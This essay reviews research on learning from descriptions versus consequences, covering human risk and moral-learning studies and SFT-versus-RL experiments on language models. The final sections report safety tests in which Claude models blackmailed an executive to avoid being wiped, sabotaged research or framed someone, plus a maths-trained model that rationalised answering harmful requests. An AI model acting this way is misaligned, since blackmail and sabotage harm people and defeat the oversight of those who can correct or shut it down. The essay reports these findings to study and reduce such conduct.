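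*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 datasets, with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but much smaller, and on one measure nearly zero, when both options were gambles. People who decided when to stop sampling missed at least one possible outcome in about a third of cases.

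Researchers still disagree about whether anything besides missing information contributes to the description-experience gap. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people simply hadn't seen enough of the rare events, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues checked this by selecting cases in which the frequencies people saw were very close to the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six gambles that had enough data. But in *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the gap consistently reversed once they corrected for biased samples. The safest conclusion is that small samples explain a large part of the gap and the rest depends on the task and the method of analysis.

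The people who learned by clicking weren't fully learning from consequences, because they didn't win or lose money on the practice clicks. But earlier experiments that paid people for every click found the same tendency, and a preliminary comparison by Wulff and colleagues suggests that, for choices between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap is about the same size whether or not each click is paid.

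These choices involve the participants' own money and test whether two learners act alike. The learners often act differently, but it isn't clear that experience produces the better result. Suppose that failing to fetch a neighbour's medicine does serious harm one time in ten. If Tom forgets seven times, there is a 48% chance that he does no serious harm, and he may conclude that forgetting doesn't matter much. Nora may have read about the one time it did. Hertwig and colleagues give a similar example about vaccination. A parent who looks up the side effects reads that about one child in 14,000 has seizures. A doctor may have vaccinated children for years without seeing this happen, so the two can disagree about how seriously to take the risk.

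Stories distort risks too, because writers are more likely to describe the neighbour who collapsed than the nine who were fine. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, regard both descriptions and experience as powerful but imperfect ways to learn about danger. Personal experience alone is a particularly weak source of values concerned with rare and serious harm, because most careless people avoid bad consequences most of the time.

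### Moral choices that turn out well or badly

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of moral learning from consequences. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each worked through 13 dilemmas based on real events and, after each choice, read what happened next.

In one dilemma, the participant is climbing a rope ladder out of a sinking ferry. A man higher up is frozen with fear and blocking the crowd below. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the others escape. The rule against killing favours leaving him alone, while adding up the likely deaths favours pushing him. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the world. In the first, the choice with the better expected outcome always turned out well, so if the participant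 pushed the man, everyone else got out. In the second, following the rule always turned out well. Participants who pushed the man read that the man's foot caught the ladder and brought it down, and that everyone drowned. Those who left him alone read that he slipped and fell, and that the others climbed to safety.

Participants increasingly chose the kind of option that had turned out well. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last when that option turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule turned out well. Before choosing, participants also rated how right each action was. These ratings changed less than the choices and showed no clear change in the second experiment, although an analysis of all the experiments together found an overall effect. Two people could therefore finish the experiment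 with similar moral judgments and still make different choices.

#### How far the lessons carried over

The experiments also tested new situations, the third sense of "match". After the dilemmas, participants said how much they agreed with statements that it is acceptable to harm some people to help more. Those who had seen cost–benefit choices succeed agreed more, by 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.42 and 0.52 in the next two. These are moderate effects from 13 short stories, on a scale that psychologists usually take to measure a stable trait.

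The effect on donations was weaker. In the second experiment, each participant divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that funds conventional medical research. The researchers carried out one decision, chosen at random. Participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The third experiment had about twice as many people and three donation decisions, and the researchers did not detect an effect across the whole group.

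The lesson carried over only among people who seemed to have learned a general strategy, such as "weighing costs and benefits works", rather than something narrower, such as "it is better to act than to do nothing". The researchers estimated which kind of lesson each person had learned from their sequence of choices. In the fourth experiment, the people who had learned a general strategy took part in a second study about two hours later, which appeared to come from different researchers at a different institution. The lesson still affected their opinions and donations, which makes it unlikely that they were just giving the experimenters what they wanted. However, nobody has shown that the effect lasts for weeks.

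General learning was much more common when cost–benefit reasoning succeeded. In the second experiment, general learning best explained the behavior of 89% of participants in that condition, but only 28% of those for whom rules worked. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because weighing costs and benefits is a single strategy, while there are many rules. A person who learns that it was right not to kill may get little help with a dilemma about fraud. If so, outcomes may be an inefficient way to teach respect for rules in general, at least unless someone points out what the cases have in common.

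#### Consequences in writing

Participants only read about the dilemmas and their outcomes, and Maier and colleagues say the closest real-world equivalent is learning from stories. Ninety percent of participants reported imagining the scenes very vividly, and the same share said the outcomes made them feel good or bad. The researchers expect real consequences to have a stronger effect, but they showed that written ones can change opinions and, for some people, donations.

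This makes the study hard to classify as learning from testimony or from consequences. The learner makes a choice and gets feedback on it, as Tom does, but the choice is imaginary and the feedback is a written paragraph, as in Nora's books. The study had no comparison group that read the same dilemmas and outcomes with somebody else making the choices. If such a group had changed just as much, the learning would have come from the accounts. If it had changed less, making the choice oneself would have added something.

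Participants also couldn't learn everything from the outcomes. To rate how good or bad each outcome was, they already had to care whether passengers drowned. They learned which way of deciding tends to lead to results they valued. And since the researchers had arranged the results, two similar people could learn opposite lessons depending on which version they got. Maier and colleagues think that differences in life experience may explain some real moral disagreements in the same way, and they suggest that people could overcome these disagreements through testimony, by telling each other what happened to them.

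#### Separating bad decisions from bad luck

A sensible learner shouldn't treat every bad outcome as evidence of a bad choice. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, tested whether people avoid this mistake. Each of the 130 participants decided 125 times whether to send a runaway wagon full of explosives and germs toward a city's reservoir or down a closed track where a colleague was working. Either choice could end harmlessly. On 30% of trials, a computer error sent the wagon the opposite way, and a symbol on the screen indicated the error.

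A model-free learner repeats whatever came before a good result, while a model-based learner uses an understanding of how the result came about. If the wagon went the wrong way by mistake and no one got hurt, the model-free learner sticks with the original choice, but the model-based learner has reason to switch because the other track turned out to be safe.

People seemed to use both kinds of learning. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. After an error, they repeated it 89% of the time either way, as would happen if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects that cancelled out. These differences are small, but they suggest that part of the influence outcomes have on moral choices doesn't depend on whether the person was responsible for them.

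*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) found that people relied more on model-free learning to avoid hurting someone else than to avoid hurting themselves. A model-free learner can pick up a useful habit of avoiding harm without being able to explain it. Such a learner might therefore act as a more thoughtful person would in familiar cases without sharing that person's understanding.

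In other experiments, the feedback is someone's judgment of what the participant did, like the scolding Tom gets from his mother. Participants in *Moral decision making on the fly* learned unfamiliar moral rules from someone correcting their decisions.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can break a bone or burn a hand without noticing, and they learn from other people which things are supposed to hurt. They are the nearest real equivalent to the second Mary, who knew suffering only from books, but most of these people have felt other kinds of suffering, such as fear, loneliness and sadness.

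Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). When asked how much painful events described in words would hurt, the patients gave much the same answers as people with normal sensation. They were also about as good at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents without visible or audible signs of the victim's pain, they rated the pain lower on average, their ratings varied more, and they felt less disturbed than people with normal sensation did.

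This mainly tests whether people make the same judgments, and the answer depends on what information they have. The patients had learned from words what hurts, and they could tell from a face when someone was suffering. They had more trouble when they had to judge from the event alone, where a person who has been hurt can imagine being in the victim's place. Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings, but the other participants' ratings were not related to their scores. Patients who cared more about other people's feelings in general could apparently make up some of the difference.

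Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron then scanned the brains of another small group of patients for *Can we share a pain we never felt?* (2009). When the patients saw other people in pain, they showed normal responses in two regions that are active both when people feel pain and when they see it in others. So these responses don't depend on having felt physical pain, though they could still depend on other kinds of distress, which the patients knew well.

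The results suggest that Nora could learn what hurts people from what they say, but she might underestimate an injury if the victim said nothing and hid how they felt. Neither study tested whether the patients were kind to people in pain, and a dozen people with a rare condition can't show how common either pattern would be in a larger group.

### What blind people know about colour

Blindness allows a similar test of understanding. John Locke thought people born blind could learn facts about colour from others but would never really understand it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues tested this idea in two studies, and the results were rather different from what Locke would have expected.

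In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 people who had been blind since birth with two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions like "elephants are grey", colour should have been one of the things they knew best.

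The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they had inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal and that it flies can infer that it has fur and is shaped something like a bird. But you can infer little about an animal's colour from how it lives. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that people might also pick up such knowledge from which words tend to occur together, even if nobody states it. On either account, the participants had learned far more from language than what they had been told directly.

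The second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), examined how people explain colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas would probably have the same colour, as would two stop signs, but that two cars might well not. They also made similar predictions about objects the researchers had invented and gave similar reasons, for instance that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose while a car's is usually a matter of taste.

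This is the best human evidence that testimony can produce understanding of something the learner has never experienced. The blind participants did well by Hills's standard for moral understanding, since they could explain why things have the colours they do and apply the explanation to new cases. They did less well on the arbitrary facts that testimony ought to convey most easily. If moral knowledge is similar, reading might be a more reliable way for Nora to learn why promises matter than to learn which remarks her neighbours count as promises.

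But the studies don't suggest that blind people know what red looks like, which is different from understanding how colours work. They also don't address motivation. A person can understand why stop signs are red without caring about it, but someone who understands why cruelty is wrong and doesn't care lacks part of a moral disposition.

### Early damage to the brain

Some people grow up with plenty of moral instruction but an impaired ability to learn from rewards and punishments. Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described two of them in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). One, a 20-year-old woman, had been run over by a car at 15 months. The other, a 23-year-old man, had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and helps people plan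 and control their actions.

Both patients came from stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well. Their general intelligence was normal. But both lied and stole, sometimes became violent, and showed little guilt. Neither punishment nor treatment had much effect. In a card game, they kept choosing options that paid well at first but lost money in the long run, and their bodies didn't show the usual signs of unease before a risky choice.

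People who suffer similar damage as adults also start to behave badly and make poor decisions, but they can usually still say what the rules are and reason about moral problems. The two patients in the 1999 study, whose damage came early in life, could not do this normally. Given a moral dilemma, they mostly talked about how to avoid getting into trouble. They seemed never to have acquired the right judgments or the right behaviour.

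One explanation is that children need to find consequences unpleasant before moral instruction can work. The two patients heard the same rules as their brothers and sisters but didn't internalize them. If this explanation is right, words alone would not have been enough for Tom either. But the damage to the prefrontal cortex may also have made it harder for the patients to consider other people's points of view, remember a rule at the right moment or learn from explanations. They had also experienced both instruction and punishment all their lives, and neither worked well.

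Later cases support the difference between early and late damage. *Arrested development* (2014), by Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues, compared patients injured in childhood with patients injured as adults. Those injured early were more willing to approve of breaking a rule or hurting someone for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such actions, as most people do. The study tested judgments about imaginary cases, and its results fit the view that people need this part of the brain more to acquire concern for others than to keep it.

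Moral judgment doesn't always survive adult brain damage intact. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that six patients with adult damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex were unusually willing to approve of sacrificing one person to save several when this meant harming that person directly. The effects of early damage also vary. Paul Eslinger and colleagues reviewed ten cases of early prefrontal damage in 2004 and found that the effects depended on which part of the prefrontal cortex was affected, so two striking patients can't represent the whole group.

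The cases are better evidence about what a learner needs in order to learn from either testimony or consequences. The woman's parents punished her and explained why, but both lessons had to work on the same damaged brain. Her history therefore can't show which of the two an undamaged child could have done without.

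## Imitation versus reward in training language models

Children learn from both words and consequences, but AI researchers can roughly separate the two in a language model. They train one copy on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and another by reward (reinforcement learning, or RL), then test both on tasks that differ from those in training. Most of these experiments concern skills such as arithmetic, or simple conduct such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

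Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) analysed each stage of RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF models performed better than SFT models on inputs unlike their training data, but their answers were less varied. Variety matters for moral advice because there are several good ways to comfort a grieving friend, and a model that always suggests the same one will sometimes give bad advice.

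RL doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed related models through successive stages of training. RL made one model's answers more varied on most tasks, probably because earlier training had already narrowed them as much as it could. The same kind of RL narrowed the answers of another model, which were still varied before RL. A third model skipped SFT and went straight to RL, and it kept a median of 94% of its original variety.

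### New rules for old games

The slogan "SFT memorises, RL generalises" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They gave a model with 11 billion weights a first round of SFT, then continued training some copies with SFT and others with RL, using equal amounts of computing. They trained the copies on two tasks under one set of rules and tested them under another.

In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each number exactly once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, for example, 10 × 3 − 4 − 2 works under the old rule, but under the new rule the model needs something like 13 + 3 + 4 × 2. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. During training it gave its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast",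 and in the test it had to give them as turns, such as "slightly right". The prompt always stated the rule in force.

The table gives the results under the new rules. The card game figures are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation figures are the percentage of individual moves that were correct.

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
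| Card game, cards shown in a picture | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, streets described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, streets shown in pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL also helped when the rules stayed the same and the pictures changed. Training on black cards raised the RL copy's success rate on games with red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT copy's fell to 13.7%. Training on routes in New York raised the RL copy's success rate on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the SFT copy's fell to 11.1%.

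RL's gains in the card game under new rules were modest, and the most striking result is how badly SFT did. The RL copies also had more than a score to learn from, because a checking program returned a short written message with the score after each attempt, and the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed ten rounds of checking, performance under the new card rule rose by 6 percentage points, compared with only half a point when they allowed one.

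RL also depended on earlier imitation. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, every RL run on the card game failed. The model produced long, rambling responses in which the scoring program could find no answer. Chu and colleagues note that other models can manage without this step. Too much SFT also caused problems. Once a copy of the model was fixed on the old rule, RL could not restore its performance under the new one.

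*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) suggests why too much SFT can make later RL less effective. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy was 0.024 after excessive SFT and 0.184 after a moderate amount. The model with excessive SFT solved slightly more maths problems at the first attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but gained less from further attempts. RL can only reward things the model sometimes does, so a model that always does the same thing has little to learn from. Developers have noticed that SFT and RL complement each other, and Jiang and colleagues report a growing trend towards combining them.

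### Copying better examples

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and then looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban instructions always called the moves up, down, left and right, but in one test the model had to answer with the numbers 1 to 4.

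In a fake version of this test, the instructions asked for numbers but only the old words counted as correct. The SFT models did almost as well on it as on the original task, so they could still push boxes but were ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, so they had never helped predict the answer. This failure is closer to that of the learner that brakes when the dashboard light is on, and its cause differs from that of the compounding errors in learning theory.

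Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions, without changing the training method. They replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each example, explained what the words meant, and gave the face cards different values. SFT models then did much better under rules they had never seen, and their success on the fake tests collapsed, as expected if they were now following the instructions.

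Varied instructions didn't teach the models to solve harder problems. Models that had copied only answers did poorly when problems had larger grids, a second box or a fifth card. They did much better after copying examples that included the reasoning. With both varied instructions and reasoning examples, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks, although Lin and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for more open-ended work.

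Lin and colleagues took the examples of reasoning from a model that had already learned each task through RL, sampling 16 of its answers to each problem and discarding the wrong ones. SFT could therefore pass on what that model had learned, but the model had to learn it from rewards first. Sliwa made the same point about human testimony.

Other researchers also trace the gap to the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training data to try to close the gap in models that handle images. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which each kind of problem has K possible answers, reached by different methods. If a test calls only for answers that each had a probability of at least 1/log K in training, an SFT model's error is at most of order 1/K³. This guarantee doesn't cover rarer answers, where RL has an advantage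 because it explores and learns a more balanced spread of answers.

### Getting worse before getting better

Some of the evidence against SFT may come from stopping training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights on long solutions to about 20,000 maths problems. A larger model had written the solutions, including its false starts and checks, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. Earlier studies had often trained for a short time, but Ren and colleagues trained for eight epochs, or passes through the data, of 80 steps each.

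The percentages below are averages over three runs, on tests that had nothing to do with the training problems.

| Test | Before training | After 20 steps | After 1 epoch | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one epoch of learning maths by imitation, the model was worse at following instructions than at the start, but after eight epochs it was better.

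The length of the answers suggests that the model picked up the look of careful reasoning before it could reason carefully. On the science questions, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 23,000 after 20 steps, then shrank to 9,000. At step 40, the model repeatedly noted that it was stuck on a geometry problem and ran out of space without answering. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

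Repeating a small set of examples helped more than going through a larger set once. For the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Training can go on too long, but Ren and colleagues saw clear signs of this only when they combined many passes with unusually large adjustments to the weights.

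The quality of the examples mattered too. Short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with steps missing, lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Examples from a simple number game, although they contained little mathematics, raised the programming score to 43.8% and the score on one set of maths problems from 77.8% to 91.5%. They apparently helped because they showed the habit of trying something, checking it and going back.

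Weaker models didn't acquire this habit. A model with 1.7 billion weights was trained on the same maths solutions and became slightly worse at maths, programming and science. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its length limit. Imitation can therefore teach a model a method of reasoning or only its outward form, depending partly on what the model could already do.

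Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-weight model with RL on the same problems, for the same number of steps. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, such as 63.3% against 51.2% in science. Results for general abilities such as following instructions were mixed. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computing and RL is sensitive to how the reward is designed. The comparison was also unequal because the SFT model was trained on a stronger model's complete reasoning, while the RL model received little more than a signal of whether its own answer was right.

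### Why learning from one's own answers preserves more

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already has. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this damage under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). They trained a small language model on maths, chemistry and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL reward depended only on whether each attempt succeeded. RL improved the new skills while barely changing performance on unrelated tests. SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused a much larger loss of earlier abilities, especially when the new task was maths.

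They explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from where it started. Suppose a model that has to write an apology produces a good short one 30% of the time, a good long one 10% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. There are two ways to make all its apologies good:

- RL that rewards any good apology can remove the bad ones and leave the other two in proportion, so that 75% are short and 25% are long. The drift from the starting model, KL(π ‖ π₀), is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.92.
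- SFT on examples that all happen to be long pushes the long apology towards 100%. The drift is then log(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the starting model's successful answers, in their original proportions, gives the perfect solution that drifts least from that model. Under idealised conditions, RL with success-or-failure rewards therefore ends at this solution, even if the reward doesn't penalise drift.

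They tested this explanation on a small neural network that had to name any even digit when shown a handwritten even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot, whichever method had trained it. This figure uses the reverse measure, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which predicted forgetting slightly better. In the language models, drift accounted for 71%.

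Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can limit forgetting as reinforcement learning (RL) does, if its examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to what the model already tended to output, the model forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model did about as well as RL.

In RL, a model learns from its own answers and from mistakes, and another experiment tested these two features separately. On the chemistry questions, a model that imitated only its own correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with full RL. A model that learned from good examples and another model's mistakes did about as badly as one trained with ordinary SFT. The benefit therefore comes from learning on-policy, meaning from the model's own answers. Nora might get a similar benefit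 by retelling a story in her own words and having a teacher approve the good versions, without making a promise to anyone.

Like the digit task, morality allows many right answers, so the theory gives a reason to teach a model new values through its own responses where possible. For example, training it to be tactful by copying someone else's letters could disturb its honesty more than rewarding the tactful letters it already writes. But these experiments did not measure honesty or kindness, and staying close to the starting model is an advantage only if that model's values were good. If it tended to flatter people, RL may preserve as much of the flattery as the reward allows.

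### Refusing harmful requests

Ren and colleagues found that the maths training that improved their models' reasoning also made the models less safe. The researchers gave the 14-billion-weight model 300 harmful requests, on subjects such as weapons and financial crime. It fully complied with 20.0% of them before training and 53.7% after eight epochs of maths. A second copy, trained on the same problems and final solutions without the exploratory reasoning, complied with 23.3%.

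The original model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long, correct solutions to maths problems, it would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A search for such phrases found this pattern in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist until it found a way past any obstacle, and that it now treated its own tendency to refuse as an obstacle. The evidence is a correlation between such phrases and compliance, so the cause remains uncertain. But a habit learned from the maths solutions seems to have changed how the model responded to requests to hurt people.

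This is a danger of reasoning more generally. Ren and colleagues did not test whether RL on the same problems would have avoided it. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found a similar effect in a model that can answer with or without thinking first. Its safety score on questions about deception was 0.90 without thinking and 0.71 with it.

Jia and colleagues used the same prompts to compare SFT and RL as ways of making reasoning models safer. The SFT models learned to imitate reasoning and responses written by another model, while the RL models wrote their own, which a reward model scored. On a test of how often models refuse requests in risky areas, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.26 to 0.59 with SFT and to 0.66 with RL. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.40 to 0.51 with SFT and to 0.58 with RL. On a second safety test, RL led by only 0.02 and 0.03.

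The choice of examples made a much bigger difference than the choice of method. SFT on another well-known safety dataset left the first model's refusal score at 0.25 and lowered the second's to 0.29. Even the good examples, which another model had written, worked well only for some models. They raised the second test's score by 0.39 for a model derived from the one that wrote them, but by 0.02 for a model with a different design and history. RL depends less on finding suitable examples because the model writes its own, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account.

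RL's results on preserving other abilities were less consistent. The 7-billion-weight model's score on graduate-level science fell from 49.2% to 47.5% with SFT but was 49.7% with RL. The 8-billion-weight model scored slightly higher with SFT (59.8%) than with RL (58.3%).

This is modest evidence that reward teaches refusal better than imitation does. The safety tests contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have looked very safe. Jia and colleagues also did not test the models against people trying to trick them, and both models were fairly small. The scores in training came from a model of people's preferences, so neither copy learned from any harm its answers caused.

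### What carries over to values

The card game, the navigation task and the maths problems all have answers that a program can check, so RL can reward solutions that no teacher has described. Moral questions seldom have such answers. Nobody can write a program that recognises a sincere apology or decides whether Tom should break his promise because his sister is ill. RL then needs a judge, and the model may learn to please the judge, as the shopping assistants learned to please their customers.

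Lin and colleagues' finding about instructions should carry over more easily, because it depends on the examples and not on the reward. A model that learns about promises from thousands of examples in which the arrangements never change might learn to ignore any message that arrives after the promise. If the friend then wrote that she was moving on Sunday instead, the model would still send someone on Saturday. Nora's stories protect her from this mistake if some of them include friends who change their plans or release people from their promises.

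Moral situations are also harder than the changed games because no one may state which rule applies. The card game's prompt includes the new rule that a king counts as 13, and nobody disputes it. When Nora meets an unfamiliar kind of promise, she has to work out for herself what matters. Following a newly stated rule shows that a model is flexible, but not that it has the moral understanding Nora needs. The changed games also gave the models no incentive to give the wrong answer, so they can't show whether either method prepares a model for temptation.

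## Experiments that teach models values through text

Anthropic has built tests in which a model has something to gain by behaving badly. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail Kyle in up to 96% of trials. Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct this behavior, largely with text. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether a model can learn from text to resist temptation.

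Researchers first considered whether faulty rewards had taught the model to blackmail people, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model couldn't take actions. In an unfamiliar setting, the model apparently treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved under its own name. If this explanation is right, the model originally learned its bad conduct from text.

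### Refusing, and saying why

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three honeypot scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and respond to them, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it didn't misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these responses reduced misconduct only to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests.

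Next, they gave Claude an extra instruction before it produced the examples, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond that way without it. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

The model resisted temptation in both sets of examples. In one response from the first set, an AI that assesses damaged boats mostly discusses the repairs and its goals, then briefly declines to sabotage a rival system. In one from the second set, an AI explains that changing performance data would falsify records, says the company is judging it by an unfair measure, and plans to object through proper channels.

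| Further training | Size in tokens | Misconduct in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they cut the sets to 8,000 examples each. They conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but the extra instructions also made the responses more open and more deferential to humans, and either change might have helped. The reasons were also part of the model's replies to the user, and its private reasoning was turned off, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would have written there.

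### Advising someone else

The last row of the table is the most surprising. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. One user protects a power grid from hackers and has to wait for human approval before any defensive step that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. He asks what the limit should be. The model declines to pick a number, explains the tradeoffs, and suggests speeding up approval and automating steps that are easy to reverse.

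Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. This is as if Nora became better at keeping promises by answering letters from people who were thinking of breaking theirs. The result counts against the idea that a learner must practise resisting temptation in order to resist it. But advising and acting are more alike for a language model than for a person, since the model does both by writing text. As far as we know, the model also has no tiredness or appetite to overcome when it acts.

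The model needed examples of good advice, not just practice in giving advice. Claude drafted an answer to each user, then reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it to fit better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

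The advice also seemed to improve behaviour more widely. The model trained on it did better overall on Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, than models trained on near-copies of the honeypots. Anthropic saw a similar contrast in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

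### Documents and stories about good character

The researchers then tried text with no example conversations to imitate. They had Claude write documents about its constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and score them for consistency with the constitution. Some of the documents were meant to be neutral or critical, as in real discussion.

The researchers added stories about AIs that behave well. About 12,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, were meant to portray good mental health. The AI in them sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of them targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary conversations with demanding users. The researchers don't know whether the psychological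 detail mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

Training on a large collection of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of trials. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 22% because they cover only the blackmail test, and the models had gone through only pretraining and a small amount of general chat training, not the full training of a released Claude model. The blackmail rate was still falling as the collection approached 350 million tokens, so more text might have helped. But at 19%, the models had not learned to resist temptation reliably.

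Anthropic reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have never blackmailed anyone in this test. It trained its recent models with documents, examples of good responses and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their perfect scores what the text contributed.

### Signs that the lesson went deeper than recitation

A model could memorise its constitution and then ignore it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different collections of documents. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to give better answers to open questions about values and to blackmail less. This is some evidence that the content influenced conduct, but it is a correlation, and the collections differed in style as well as size. Better recall also did not always come with better values, since RL improved the models' recall without improving their answers to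 the open questions.

The researchers also tested whether later training would erase what a model had learned. They prepared four versions of a smaller model. One had only general SFT. The other three had also trained on constitutional documents, and two of these then had further SFT, one on harmlessness and the other on the model's own values. The researchers then gave all four the same RL, which rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that behaved better before RL stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in doing admirable things.

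The models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that their learning was incomplete. The difference remained after the researchers added high-quality examples of an assistant expressing the right values, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suspect that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has read about. Similarly, Nora could know exactly what her family believes about promises without being sure she believes it too.

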